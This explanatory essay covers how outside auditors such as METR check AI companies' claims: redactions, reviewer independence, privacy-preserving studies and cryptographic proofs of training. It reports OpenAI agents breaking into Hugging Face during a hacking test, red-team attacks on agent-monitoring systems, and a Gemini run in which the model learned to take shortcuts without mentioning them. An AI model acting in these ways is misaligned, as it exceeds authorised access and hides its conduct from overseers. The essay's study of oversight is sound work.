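Outsiders need more than a report to answer some questions. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

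Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR discloses this at the start of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and the disclosure lets readers know that those conclusions rest largely on material they can't see. Readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted that material the same way, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

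In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, because it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Outsiders can also test a company's defences without publishing the design. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the company. A researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

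Customer data need a different arrangement, because even a trusted researcher shouldn't read people's chats without their consent. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse its models, but it could not block a finding for being inconvenient. In each study it altered or removed some categories, less than 5% of the total, because they described how users had got round its safeguards, and it explained this to the researchers.

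Protecting privacy made the results somewhat less accurate, because nobody could read the conversations to check whether Claude had classified them correctly. The groups tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers, but people in those chats used AI more casually. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to the private conversations.

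### How independent are the reviewers?

In all these cases the company chose which outsiders to let in and often what they could examine. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover. It left out a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans for preventing another. OpenAI could also redact almost any non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public one, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others.

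OpenAI relaxed some of the limits when the investigators objected. It had planned to give them two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. METR now wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder.

A company may also be able to stop a critical review from appearing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But people who see only published reviews can't tell how many others companies have blocked.

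METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces, and none had the right to approve the public report. However, each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had started and then left.

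The need for access can also make a reviewer more cautious, as METR acknowledges. In its work with the four companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and was selective about which redactions it challenged. During the OpenAI investigation, its staff knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

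METR takes no payment from companies for these assessments, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. Funders committed about $71 million to METR in the first part of 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money, but it does need their permission for further assessments.

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the company choose the auditor and the scope of the audit, because an auditor the company can't turn away has less reason to write a lenient report. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where American law sets rules to keep auditors independent of the firms they audit. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends its own inspectors into nuclear facilities. In Europe, the AI Office can already demand access to a model.

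Outsiders also can't repeat work that relies on private evidence, which is how scientists usually catch each other's mistakes. A second auditor with the same access could repeat it for them. The company could keep a sealed copy of the evidence so that a later auditor could examine exactly what the first one saw. These steps would make audits more expensive and let more people see the company's secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit them and nobody can erase what they know. Still, auditors are attractive targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

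An independent auditor can check a company's promise only if it is specific enough to show what would break it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Even with access to every internal document, an auditor couldn't tell whether a company had broken a promise worded that way.

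### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

Technical proofs could reduce the need to trust either the company or its auditor. They usually start with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large secret file from its fingerprint, but changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint. A company can therefore publish the fingerprint of its training data without revealing the data, and it can't later swap the data unnoticed.

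One kind of proof, called attested training, relies on trusted hardware. This is a processor with a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and the developer trains the model inside it. The chip calculates fingerprints of the code, the data and the finished weights, then uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement linking them. An outsider can check the signature to confirm that this code and these data produced these weights, without seeing any of them.

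Zingg and colleagues point out that attested training requires users to trust the company that vouches for the chip instead of the developer, and to trust that nobody has broken into the sealed area. Hardware limits have so far confined the method to small models and to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a manufacturer to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that they are different. Your friend holds them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether he did. You can always tell if the colours differ, but if they were the same you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times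 in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

A developer could in principle use a similar proof to show that it had trained its model on the data with the published fingerprint. This would be expensive because the proof has to cover every calculation in the training, and proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. If it took 1,000 times as much, the proof for a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $10 billion. Zingg and colleagues consider these proofs too expensive to be practical for developers at present.

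Other methods require less from the developer but have different weaknesses. In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps records made during training, which a verifier can use to check parts of the process. Zingg and colleagues judge that this isn't robust enough to provide sufficient guarantees. Verifiable training, the method that has worked on a model with a billion weights, requires a lot of computing power from the verifier.

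Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the data were lawful or free of planted text. An auditor could help by examining the data in private and confirming their fingerprint. The proof would then show that the company had trained the model on the data the auditor saw and had not prepared a cleaner set for the inspection.

### What two published details cost

Sometimes a company can inform the public by publishing a single fact, without an auditor or a proof. Google did so in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to its written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, an apparent improvement, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't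 penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result helps outsiders interpret what other companies publish. If a developer announces that its model's reasoning rarely mentions cheating, people now have good reason to ask whether training discouraged the model from mentioning it, and an auditor with outside-the-box access could find out.

Google gave its rivals the result of a failed experiment. Developers usually have most reason to protect that kind of information, but this result was probably of little use to rivals. OpenAI had explained in 2024 why it didn't want to train a model to keep its reasoning presentable, so the danger was already known, and the percentages don't help anyone build a more capable model. The main drawback for Google was presumably the embarrassment of admitting the mistake.

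OpenAI probably gave up more in November 2026, when it published the figures that METR used to calculate a roughly sevenfold acceleration. Rivals can learn from them that such a speed-up is possible, which makes it easier to justify spending money on looking for it.

OpenAI limited what rivals could learn by testing the models on its own code. Without the code, rivals can't run their own models on it to see exactly how far behind they are. For the same reason, outsiders can't settle Toby Ord's doubt about whether the acceleration is real. OpenAI could help by letting an auditor run the same 13 models on a larger sample inside the company and publish only the scores.
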